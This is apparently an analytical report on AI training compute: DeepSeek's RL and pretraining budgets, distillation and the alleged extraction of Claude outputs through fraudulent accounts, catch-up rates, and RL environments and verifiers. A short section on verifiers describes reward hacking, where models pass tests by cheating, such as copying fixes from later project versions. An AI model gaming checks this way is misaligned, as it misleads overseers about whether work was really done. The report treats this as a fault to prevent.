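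The report does not give the hours themselves. DeepSeek used RL to train a separate specialist model in each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then trained the final model on the specialists' outputs, followed by thousands more steps of RL. It is unclear whether the 10 percent includes the compute used to train the specialists. DeepSeek reports that performance kept improving as the RL budget grew, and expects more RL to improve it further.

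DeepSeek also reduced the compute needed to process long texts. Normally, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the compute grows with the square of the text's length. In V3.2, a small component called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the main model compares the new token with only the 2,048 that score highest. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one in 64. The indexer's scoring takes far less compute than the full comparison would.

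Adapting the model to this method took further training on 944 billion tokens. At V3's pretraining speed, that would be about 170,000 GPU hours, more than the total listed for R1-Zero and R1 combined. Scores hardly changed, so a benchmark comparison would show almost no benefit from this training, but the method reduced the compute needed for long attempts during RL and long answers for users.

DeepSeek penalized V3.2 for long reasoning to keep it affordable. It also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty and only on reasoning tasks. The table compares both with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and shows the number of tokens in parentheses.

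| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) | 83.3% (18,000) |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) | 2708 (22,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 91.9% (8,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | 37.7% (15,000) |

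On the mathematics and programming tests, Speciale roughly matched Gemini with 2.5 and 3.5 times as many tokens. On the two tests that need more scientific and general knowledge, it used at least twice as many tokens and still scored six or seven points lower. Speciale's different training data contributed to its scores, so the table does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. But the results fit DeepSeek's explanation that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer total FLOP. DeepSeek planned to close this gap with more pretraining.

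### V4 and the return to pretraining

DeepSeek carried out that plan in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, for about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pro's base model improved most on factual knowledge. It scored 55.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, compared with 28.3 percent for V3.2's base model. It gained only four points on a standard set of mathematics problems. Flash's base model used about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3 but still beat V3.2's base model on most tests, so better data and design also account for part of Pro's improvement.

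The report's accounts of pretraining and post-training give no GPU-hours or costs, and no split of compute between the two. DeepSeek again trained specialists with RL, this time more than ten, but it did not finish with RL on the combined model as it had before. Instead, the final model generated its own responses, and training moved its probability for each possible next token toward that of the relevant specialist. A cost table like V3's, which lists only the final model's training, would therefore leave out most of V4's RL.

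Comparing Pro and Flash is another way to see how far extra thinking can replace pretraining, because DeepSeek trained both with the same recipe. Pro's pretraining used about 3.9 times as much compute as Flash's. DeepSeek tested each model without thinking, at high effort and at maximum effort.

| Benchmark | Flash, maximum | Pro, no thinking | Pro, high | Pro, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMOAnswerBench | 88.4% | 35.3% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
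| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.8% | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 34.1% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 56.9% | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |

In the first two rows, Flash at maximum effort matches Pro at high effort, so more thinking makes up for the smaller pretraining run. Flash is also cheaper unless it writes more than 12 times as many tokens, since DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million output tokens for Flash and $3.48 for Pro, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. In the last two rows, Flash at maximum effort does worse than Pro with no thinking. Pro also has nearly six times as many total parameters, which gives it more room to store facts, so its advantage there is not due to pretraining compute alone.

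### Whether DeepSeek bought the cheap gains first

The order of events fits the idea that a follower starts with RL that takes little compute. For about a year after V3, DeepSeek kept a base model of the same size and raised RL compute from about 4 percent of pretraining compute to more than 10 percent. It released a model with three times as much pretraining compute only after that.

V3's cluster of 2,048 chips could have completed R1-Zero's RL in about two days, and an RL run using 10 percent of V3's pretraining compute in five and a half. Ten times that budget would take 54 days, as long as pretraining V3, and a hundred times would take a year and a half. After V3.2, DeepSeek could therefore increase RL tenfold once more without a much larger cluster, but a second tenfold increase would require one. At Ord's exchange rate, a tenfold increase in RL from 10 percent of pretraining compute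 already takes nearly as much compute as an equally useful increase in pretraining, so this was a sensible point to return to pretraining.

However, scaling up RL before replacing the base model would also make sense for a leading company. OpenAI did the same if SemiAnalysis is right that it used GPT-4o as the base for several generations of reasoning models. The small absolute amount of compute that RL needed mattered more to DeepSeek because it let a company with few chips copy the most valuable part of the new method within months of o1's release.

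The evidence on whether that advantage has ended is mixed. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening on complex tasks, and named low post-training budgets as one cause. This is consistent with leaders scaling RL beyond what followers could afford. In 2026, DeepSeek estimated from reasoning benchmarks that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months. That does not suggest it has fallen much further behind, although followers have done best on these benchmarks. DeepSeek has not published V4's RL hours, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept up by matching the leaders' RL spending or by using its compute better.

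### Experiments and chips outside the tables

DeepSeek's results may instead owe much to compute it has not reported. The V3 cluster alone could supply 17.9 million GPU-hours in a year, more than six times the hours listed for V3. DeepSeek has not disclosed how it used the rest, but Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute at other developers, and DeepSeek is probably not very different. GPU-hours also leave out part of what RL requires, such as the system DeepSeek built for V4 to run hundreds of thousands of isolated software environments at once.

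Estimates of V3's real cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. US officials had also suspected DeepSeek of holding H100 chips it was not allowed to have. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 arrived before US restrictions took effect, but this does not show what other chips the company had. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was chip bans, never money. That supports the view that its chips were limited, but also suggests that it could afford many experiments on the chips it had.

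Unreported experiments could also change the split between stages. If five failed runs as large as R1-Zero had preceded the successful one, RL would have taken 23 percent as many hours as V3's final pretraining run. DeepSeek presumably ran many pretraining experiments too, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than the published one.

The rival reading is convincing about DeepSeek's total compute but is a much weaker objection to the hours listed for each run, which are consistent with V3's size and the speed of the chips. The listed hours can fairly be compared with another developer's final runs, such as Llama 3.1's, but comparing them with a leading developer's total compute can greatly exaggerate the gap. For example, if a leading developer uses 100 million GPU-hours a year on chips of the same speed, that is 36 times the hours listed for V3 but only 5.6 times what V3's cluster could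 supply in a year. The second ratio would be even lower if DeepSeek had other chips.

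## Evidence on distillation and published recipes as substitutes for compute

DeepSeek's tables list the hours its own chips ran. A follower can also benefit from compute that another company paid for, by training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) or copying a published training method. Copying a method lets the follower skip experiments, and distillation also lets it skip much of the reinforcement learning (RL).

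### Why a reasoning trace is cheap to learn from

If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1 percent of its attempts, it needs 100 attempts on average to produce one correct reasoning trace. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on one takes 6, so finding and learning from a correct trace takes 100 × 2 + 6 = 206 FLOP per parameter for each token in it. A developer who gets the trace from a stronger model needs only the 6 FLOP for training, about 34 times less, because the stronger model's developer has already spent the compute on the search.

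The saving shrinks as the follower's model improves. Without a teacher, a model that succeeds half the time needs 2 × 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP, only 1.7 times as much as with one. Distillation therefore helps most on problems the follower's model almost never solves, where RL would produce mostly failures and little learning signal.

A trace also contains more to learn from than a score does. According to Ord, a pass-or-fail verifier gives at most one bit of information about a whole attempt. A follower trains its model on a trace token by token, as in pretraining, so the model learns from everything a successful solver wrote, including where the solver checked a result or gave up on an approach.

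A follower that has the teacher's weights can train on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, as DeepSeek did with its own specialist models for V4. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text it generates.

### Experiments with a teacher

The R1 paper directly compares distillation with RL. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL, and fine-tuned another copy, without RL, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The fine-tuned copy did much better on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and led by 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on a coding benchmark. If the RL steps were as large as R1-Zero's and the texts were equally long, fine-tuning took roughly a quarter as many FLOP as RL.

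| Student | Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | RL, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | RL, 17,920 GPU-hours | 67.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, 1,800 GPU-hours | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on 1,000 traces from Gemini, 7 GPU-hours | 50.0% |

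The 26-point gap partly reflects the particular RL recipe used. Two months later, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained largely with RL, scored 79.5 percent on the same test.

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) has a cleaner test, because it applies RL and distillation separately to the same 8-billion-parameter model, which initially scored 55 percent. RL added about 13 points, while distillation added about 19 in a tenth of the GPU-hours. Distillation also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90 to 93 percent, while RL left that share unchanged. However, the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which a rival could not get from a closed model's text. The GPU-hours also exclude the teacher's training.

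The last row of the table comes from s1, a 2025 experiment by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues. They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model, then selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Fine-tuning on those 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the AIME score from 26.7 to 50 percent. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3 percent, one more problem out of 30. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7 percent. Making the model trained on the selected 1,000 continue when it tried to stop reasoning raised its score from 50 to 56.7 percent.

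The thousand examples probably taught the model to use mathematics it had already learned from the 18 trillion tokens of its pretraining, since so few examples cannot teach much mathematics. A follower trying to repeat this result therefore needs a strong base model, which reasoning traces do not provide.

A stronger teacher is not always necessary. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained an American open model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. When they trained the same model on its own outputs instead, it reached the same score. The three work for CTGT, which sells such models, and finance is a narrow field. But the result fits the arithmetic above, because a model that already solves many of the problems can produce its own correct traces with little compute. In distillation studies without such a control,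 some of the gains attributed to the teacher may be ones the student could have made alone.

The same study found that the teacher, V4 Flash, was 45 points more censored on China-sensitive questions than on matched questions. The students learned the skill in the training examples without the teacher's other behaviors, and were no more censored than the untouched base model.

### What a published method saves

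A follower that copies a published method can skip the experiments that led to it, but it still has to generate every rollout. DAPO, an RL recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, shows how much such experiments can improve results. Its developers used the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model as DeepSeek. The model scored 30 percent on AIME 2024 when trained with a standard method and 50 percent when trained with the finished recipe. The finished recipe took about half as many steps as DeepSeek's run, which reached 47 percent. The largest single improvement, 8 points, came from replacing problems that the model had solved on every attempt or on none.

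Anyone can now use the recipe to gain those 20 points without repeating the trial runs. But the model trained with it still scored 23 points lower than the copy DeepSeek had trained on examples generated by R1.

The most compute a published method can save a follower depends on how much its developers used for experiments. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the study that produced ScaleRL, and their longest run took 100,000. A follower that repeated only that run would need about a quarter of the total. Likewise, if final runs take a fifth of a leader's research compute, a follower that knew the methods perfectly would need only a fifth as much. The real saving is smaller, because the best settings differ between models, so the follower has to run some trials of its own.

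A leader can also read published papers, including DeepSeek's on processing long texts with less compute, so a published method may leave the ratio between the two sides unchanged. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a company can close an account that is being used to distill its model.

### The dispute over training on American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs for distillation. Anthropic later made a larger claim about Alibaba. The table uses counts from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation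 of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, an American think tank that works on technology and national security.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
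| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

The alleged uses went beyond copying answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for RL by having it grade answers against a rubric, and that companies also use such access to generate RL tasks. A leader's model can therefore replace a follower's verifiers and task writers as well as its rollouts.

The White House made a similar accusation against China in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a more detailed joint advisory. They said the practice dated to "at least late 2024" and that the Chinese government likely knew about it, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).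 The agencies named six companies, adding StepFun and Z.ai to the four Anthropic had named.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, says that the advisory gave no evidence and that many US companies had trained on Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies accused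 in February had replied publicly by publication.

Anthropic's counts deserve some caution because no outsider has verified them, and the company competes with the developers it accuses and argues in the same post for export controls on chips. But the ministries' replies mostly defend distillation as normal and do not address particular accounts or models. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the US Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The claim that Chinese developers have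 trained on American models is well supported, but there is much less evidence on how much this training helped them.

### How much distillation could explain

The alleged numbers of exchanges are large for a fine-tuning set but small for a pretraining set. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges equal less than a fifth of R1's fine-tuning examples. MiniMax's alleged 13 million are about 2.5 times the number of attempts in R1-Zero's whole RL run. If each exchange had replaced one such attempt, MiniMax would have saved about 250,000 GPU-hours, or 9 percent of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

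That figure could be far too low or too high. An exchange is worth many attempts if the follower's own model nearly always fails, but very little if it is one step in a long task or was never used for training. Still, the comparison suggests that distillation on the alleged scale could replace a large part of post-training, and that the follower would still need the compute for pretraining.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies also claimed distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. Nearly all the GPU hours behind that figure went into pretraining, and their number is plausible for a model of V3's size. Distillation could have saved DeepSeek some RL and data collection that the total excludes, but it cannot account for much of the total itself.

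Benchmarks do not settle the question either. SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's capability index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. Unless distillation started well before the date the agencies give, it can have contributed only to the last part of the narrowing. The gap then widened while, according to the agencies, distillation was under way. SCSP recognizes real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark data cannot separate them from gains due to distillation.

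One possible source of those gains is more efficient attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of these calculations by an order of magnitude because they had less compute. This could explain low costs without distillation, but a company could easily do both.

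tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list several other contributions from the United States: smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff, and the use of American models to speed up research. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and because it is comparatively fixable. They also ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. A follower that depended heavily on distillation would soon run out of better outputs to learn from, while one with mostly homegrown methods would keep closing the gap.

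### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Distillation, published methods and a follower's own improvements all reduce the compute needed to reach a level that someone else has reached. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, estimates that the three together reduce it 16- to 60-fold each year. For each of a series of score thresholds on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, MIRI found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year. The average, weighted by judgments of how reliable each threshold is, was about 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. MIRI expects a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

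The estimated yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a threshold is twofold for one threshold and 30,000-fold for another. Excluding the 30,000-fold estimate lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the threshold behind that estimate, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Methods couldn't have improved that much in a week, so the drop mainly reflects the large amount of compute xAI had used for the result. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method and found rates from 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about ten, but considered the method unreliable.

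Even a reliable line would not measure what followers save overall, because the compute figures generally leave out post-training, inference and the compute that went into a teacher. In one of MIRI's checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasoned at length before answering, and cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens. The two models were about equally capable before post-training, so some of the apparent fall in training compute was a shift to inference. Later developers may also have trained toward the benchmarks in the index, which would further inflate the rate. Several leading models have no published compute figures, which could instead make the rate look too low.

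A reasonable estimate seems to be that the training compute needed to match an old benchmark score falls about tenfold a year or somewhat more. At 16-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would match a given score after 10 months, and at 60-fold, after a little under 7.

### The lag of open-weight models in December 2026

Open-weight models have recently followed closed models faster than that. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale designed for comparisons over time, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score.

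| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had grown by 29 days since November 4 only because no better open model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Amazon has plenty of chips, so access to compute alone does not determine a company's lag.

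At a catch-up rate of 16- to 60-fold a year, a lag of 64 days would offset a compute ratio of only about 1.6 to 2. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with much less than half of Fable 5.1's compute, either Moonshot was more efficient than the catch-up estimates suggest or the index overstates its model's capability. Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5.1's compute, so outsiders cannot tell which.

The index may understate the lag. In late October, Artificial Analysis revised its other scale, the Intelligence Index, adding more real software engineering, scientific tasks and unpublished tests. Qi (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the previous version to 12th on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the new version exposes gaps in long, autonomous work that older benchmarks missed. A lag of three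 months thus fairly describes one set of tests but is probably too short for difficult agentic work.

### What a follower cannot copy

Axios reports that the White House has argued that distilled models rest on "fragile foundations". Kimi's fall in the rankings is consistent with that view, but a model can do worse on harder tests for many reasons, and nobody has shown that distillation was the cause. An estimate from the customer side is also consistent with the rankings. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures business use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost, while American models kept an advantage on the most complex ones.

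A follower also cannot distill a model that does not yet exist. But DeepSeek found that applying RL to its distilled models improved them further, so a follower can use a teacher to get started and then go on alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's conclusion that China "can never get ahead" because its companies distill American models is therefore too strong. Once a follower goes on alone, however, it has to spend compute on its own failed attempts, as the leader did.

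Leaders can make the starting point harder to reach. Many closed models now show customers only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, so a follower gets the answer without the search that led to it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces, but a reconstructed explanation may not match the reasoning that produced the answer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced further technical limits on extracting reasoning. Followers can still use open models with visible traces as teachers, but these models can pass on only what they can do themselves.

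A leader can also keep its best model private. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with models they had not released. Competitors cannot distill such models, and omitting them from the chart makes followers look closer to the leader than they are.

The tighter limits could eventually show how much distillation helped. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and other Chinese models. But Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers at about the same time. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Chinese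 releases slow in 2027, analysts will struggle to tell how much of the slowdown comes from reduced distillation and how much from reduced access to chips.

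## Evidence on training environments and verifiers as inputs that chips do not buy

A follower that stops learning from a stronger model has to generate its own rollouts, which requires tasks as well as chips. RL improves a model only if the tasks suit its current ability and a verifier scores its attempts correctly. Two developers with equal RL compute can therefore get very different results.

### What an environment contains

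An environment is the setting where a model attempts tasks. It includes the tools the model can use, such as a command line or a web browser, and a starting state, such as a set of files or a simulated website. Each task adds a prompt, which states the objective, and a verifier, which scores the result. In a typical coding environment, the starting state is a software project with a known bug, and the verifier runs tests that fail until the model fixes the bug.

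Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI at startups that build environments and at companies that train models. They report that a copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one. Companies use environments mainly for RL, but also to collect successful attempts for fine-tuning. One founder said that trailing laboratories tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

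### Attempts that teach nothing

RL that compares attempts at the same task teaches a model nothing when all of them fail or all succeed. For GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that a group of *G* attempts with *k* successes gives a signal of size √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. With eight attempts, the signal is largest at four successes, where it is 0.5. It is still 0.33 with one success and falls to 0 with none or eight, so most of the waste comes from groups in which every attempt has the same result.

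If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all eight succeed or all eight fail is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. The table shows how this affects the compute needed.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight with no signal | Attempts generated per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,004 |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |
| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 50% | 1% | 8 |
| 90% | 43% | 14 |
| 99% | 92% | 104 |

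Larger groups do not solve this problem. If the model solves a task 1 percent of the time, about half of the groups of 64 attempts are useful, but each takes eight times as much compute to generate as a group of 8.

Such tasks can make up most of a difficult training set. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent within 16 attempts. Giving the model the beginning of a correct solution and letting it finish made many of the others usable. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative performance. The correlation is limited evidence that these failures hold back training, because a worse model fails more often whether or not they do.

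Developers can avoid some of the waste with software. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compares 80 methods for making rollouts use less compute or become more useful. One of them, GRESO, uses a model's past results to skip tasks that will probably give no signal. It matched the original performance with 3.35 times fewer rollouts and halved the training time, but a filter like this can only choose among tasks the developer already has.

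The supply of useful tasks also shrinks as the model improves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. A good collection therefore includes some tasks that are still too hard but become useful later in training.

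### Attempts that teach the wrong thing

A faulty verifier can do more harm than an unsuitable task. Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a program. One attempt repairs it properly, three pass the tests by cheating and four fail. All four passing attempts get the same positive score, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to cheating, and more compute makes the model better at cheating.

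This is known as reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to it was the most important quality of an environment. In some coding tasks, for example, the model could look up later versions of the project and copy the fix. Verifiers rarely work on the first try, and one founder said that finding the loopholes takes "many many iterations". Another common fault is a copied website with so many bugs that the model learns little about using the real one.

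### How companies make environments and what they cost

Public software projects are the cheapest source of coding tasks. According to SemiAnalysis, SWE-rebench, a collection of such tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects and kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model then wrote installation instructions for each project, and software ran the tests with and without the fix. After these steps, 21,336 tasks remained, about 5 percent of the proposed changes. Another method, SWE-smith, has a model insert faults into working programs, which produces more tasks from each project.

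Tasks from other kinds of work usually need people. Engineers build a copy of the software, and accountants, doctors or other specialists write the tasks and decide what a good answer looks like. The table gives reported prices.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
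| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive instead of shared access | 4 to 5 times as much | Barber and Denain |

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 startups selling environments in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor sell them too. The Information reports that one startup, Fleet, went from $1 million to more than $60 million in annualized revenue within months, and was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million. Another, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July 2026 from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

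The largest developers both buy and build environments. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors, and that OpenAI uses fewer but spends more on data overall. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds environments and manages vendors and another that builds realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI was hiring researchers to develop RL with simulators, self-play and synthetic feedback. xAI had 27 openings for work on human data. These openings indicate what the companies want to expand, but they don't measure how many people already do the work.

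Total budgets are known only from press reports. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. ForkLog, a news site, reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's R&D compute at about $19 billion for 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. On these numbers, OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments in 2025 was about a tenth of its spending on R&D compute.

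### How much to spend on a task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should spend about as much on a task as on the compute that uses it. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, those attempts cost $480, or $2,400 if the task is used in five training runs. Pairing a $100 task with that much compute would risk wasting most of the compute. They predicted in August 2025 that leading companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

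The three founded Mechanize, which sells such tasks, so they have an interest in high prices. Their estimate also assumes attempts five times as long as those they were seeing at the time, and it prices the chips by what they could earn from customers instead of what they cost to run. An estimate on Redwood Research's blog puts the compute for a difficult software task at only $10 to $1,000. A reader replied that this was too low by one or two orders of magnitude.

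Prices have risen less than Erdil and colleagues expected. The usual price range in Barber and Denain's interviews ends at $2,000, and Mechanize itself later said that laboratories were buying many cheaper environments and paying more per test case for evaluations. But the argument that tasks and compute complement each other does not depend on the exact price, and it fits Denain's view that more varied tasks helped improve the returns to RL after o3.

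### Tasks that DeepSeek's models built

*DeepSeek-V3.2* is the most detailed public account of a company behind the frontier making its own training tasks. DeepSeek trained the model on about 85,000 tasks, and its RL compute budget was more than 10 percent of its pretraining compute.

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
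| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real projects | Taken from GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real programming tools | Taken from existing sources |
| General tasks with tools | 4,417 | Built by models | Written by models |

At $200 to $2,000 each, 85,000 tasks would have cost between $17 million and $170 million to buy. The comparison is rough because the tasks DeepSeek made may be simpler than those vendors sell.

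The last row includes 1,827 environments that an AI agent built. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent first collected data from the internet and stored it in a database. It then wrote tools for looking things up, a simple task, a program that solved the task with those tools, and a second program that checked the solution. It revised the two programs until the solution passed, then made the task harder and repeated the process. Finally, DeepSeek ran RL on the resulting tasks and kept only those that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

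One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with limits on the second day's spending that depend on the price of the hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a short program can check a proposed plan, so a model can write useful tasks that it usually cannot solve. On 50 sampled general tasks, the DeepSeek model that had generated them succeeded on 12 percent of first attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 34 percent and GPT-5 on 62 percent.

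*DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that RL on the synthetic general tasks alone substantially improved a fine-tuned model on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not trained in. An earlier model trained with RL only on search and code showed no improvement on these benchmarks. For this kind of work, more RL compute would probably have achieved little without the new tasks.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a follower can match the tasks a leader buys. DeepSeek did not compare its tasks with purchased ones, and all the synthetic tasks had answers that a program could check. The method also uses chips to write the tasks, test them and attempt each one up to 100 times. A leader can use the same published method with more chips and a better model.

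### The compute that scoring takes

Checking a number against the correct answer takes almost no compute. Running a program's tests uses ordinary processors rather than AI chips, but the AI chips may have to wait for the results. If rollouts take 20 minutes and the slowest tests another 5, chips with no other work are idle for a fifth of the 25 minutes. Gholipour and colleagues note that running tests and querying a judge model can both delay each training step, although generating rollouts usually takes longer. They cite measurements in which generation took from 70 to more than 90 percent of the time. In their own measurements, it took 49 to 58 percent.

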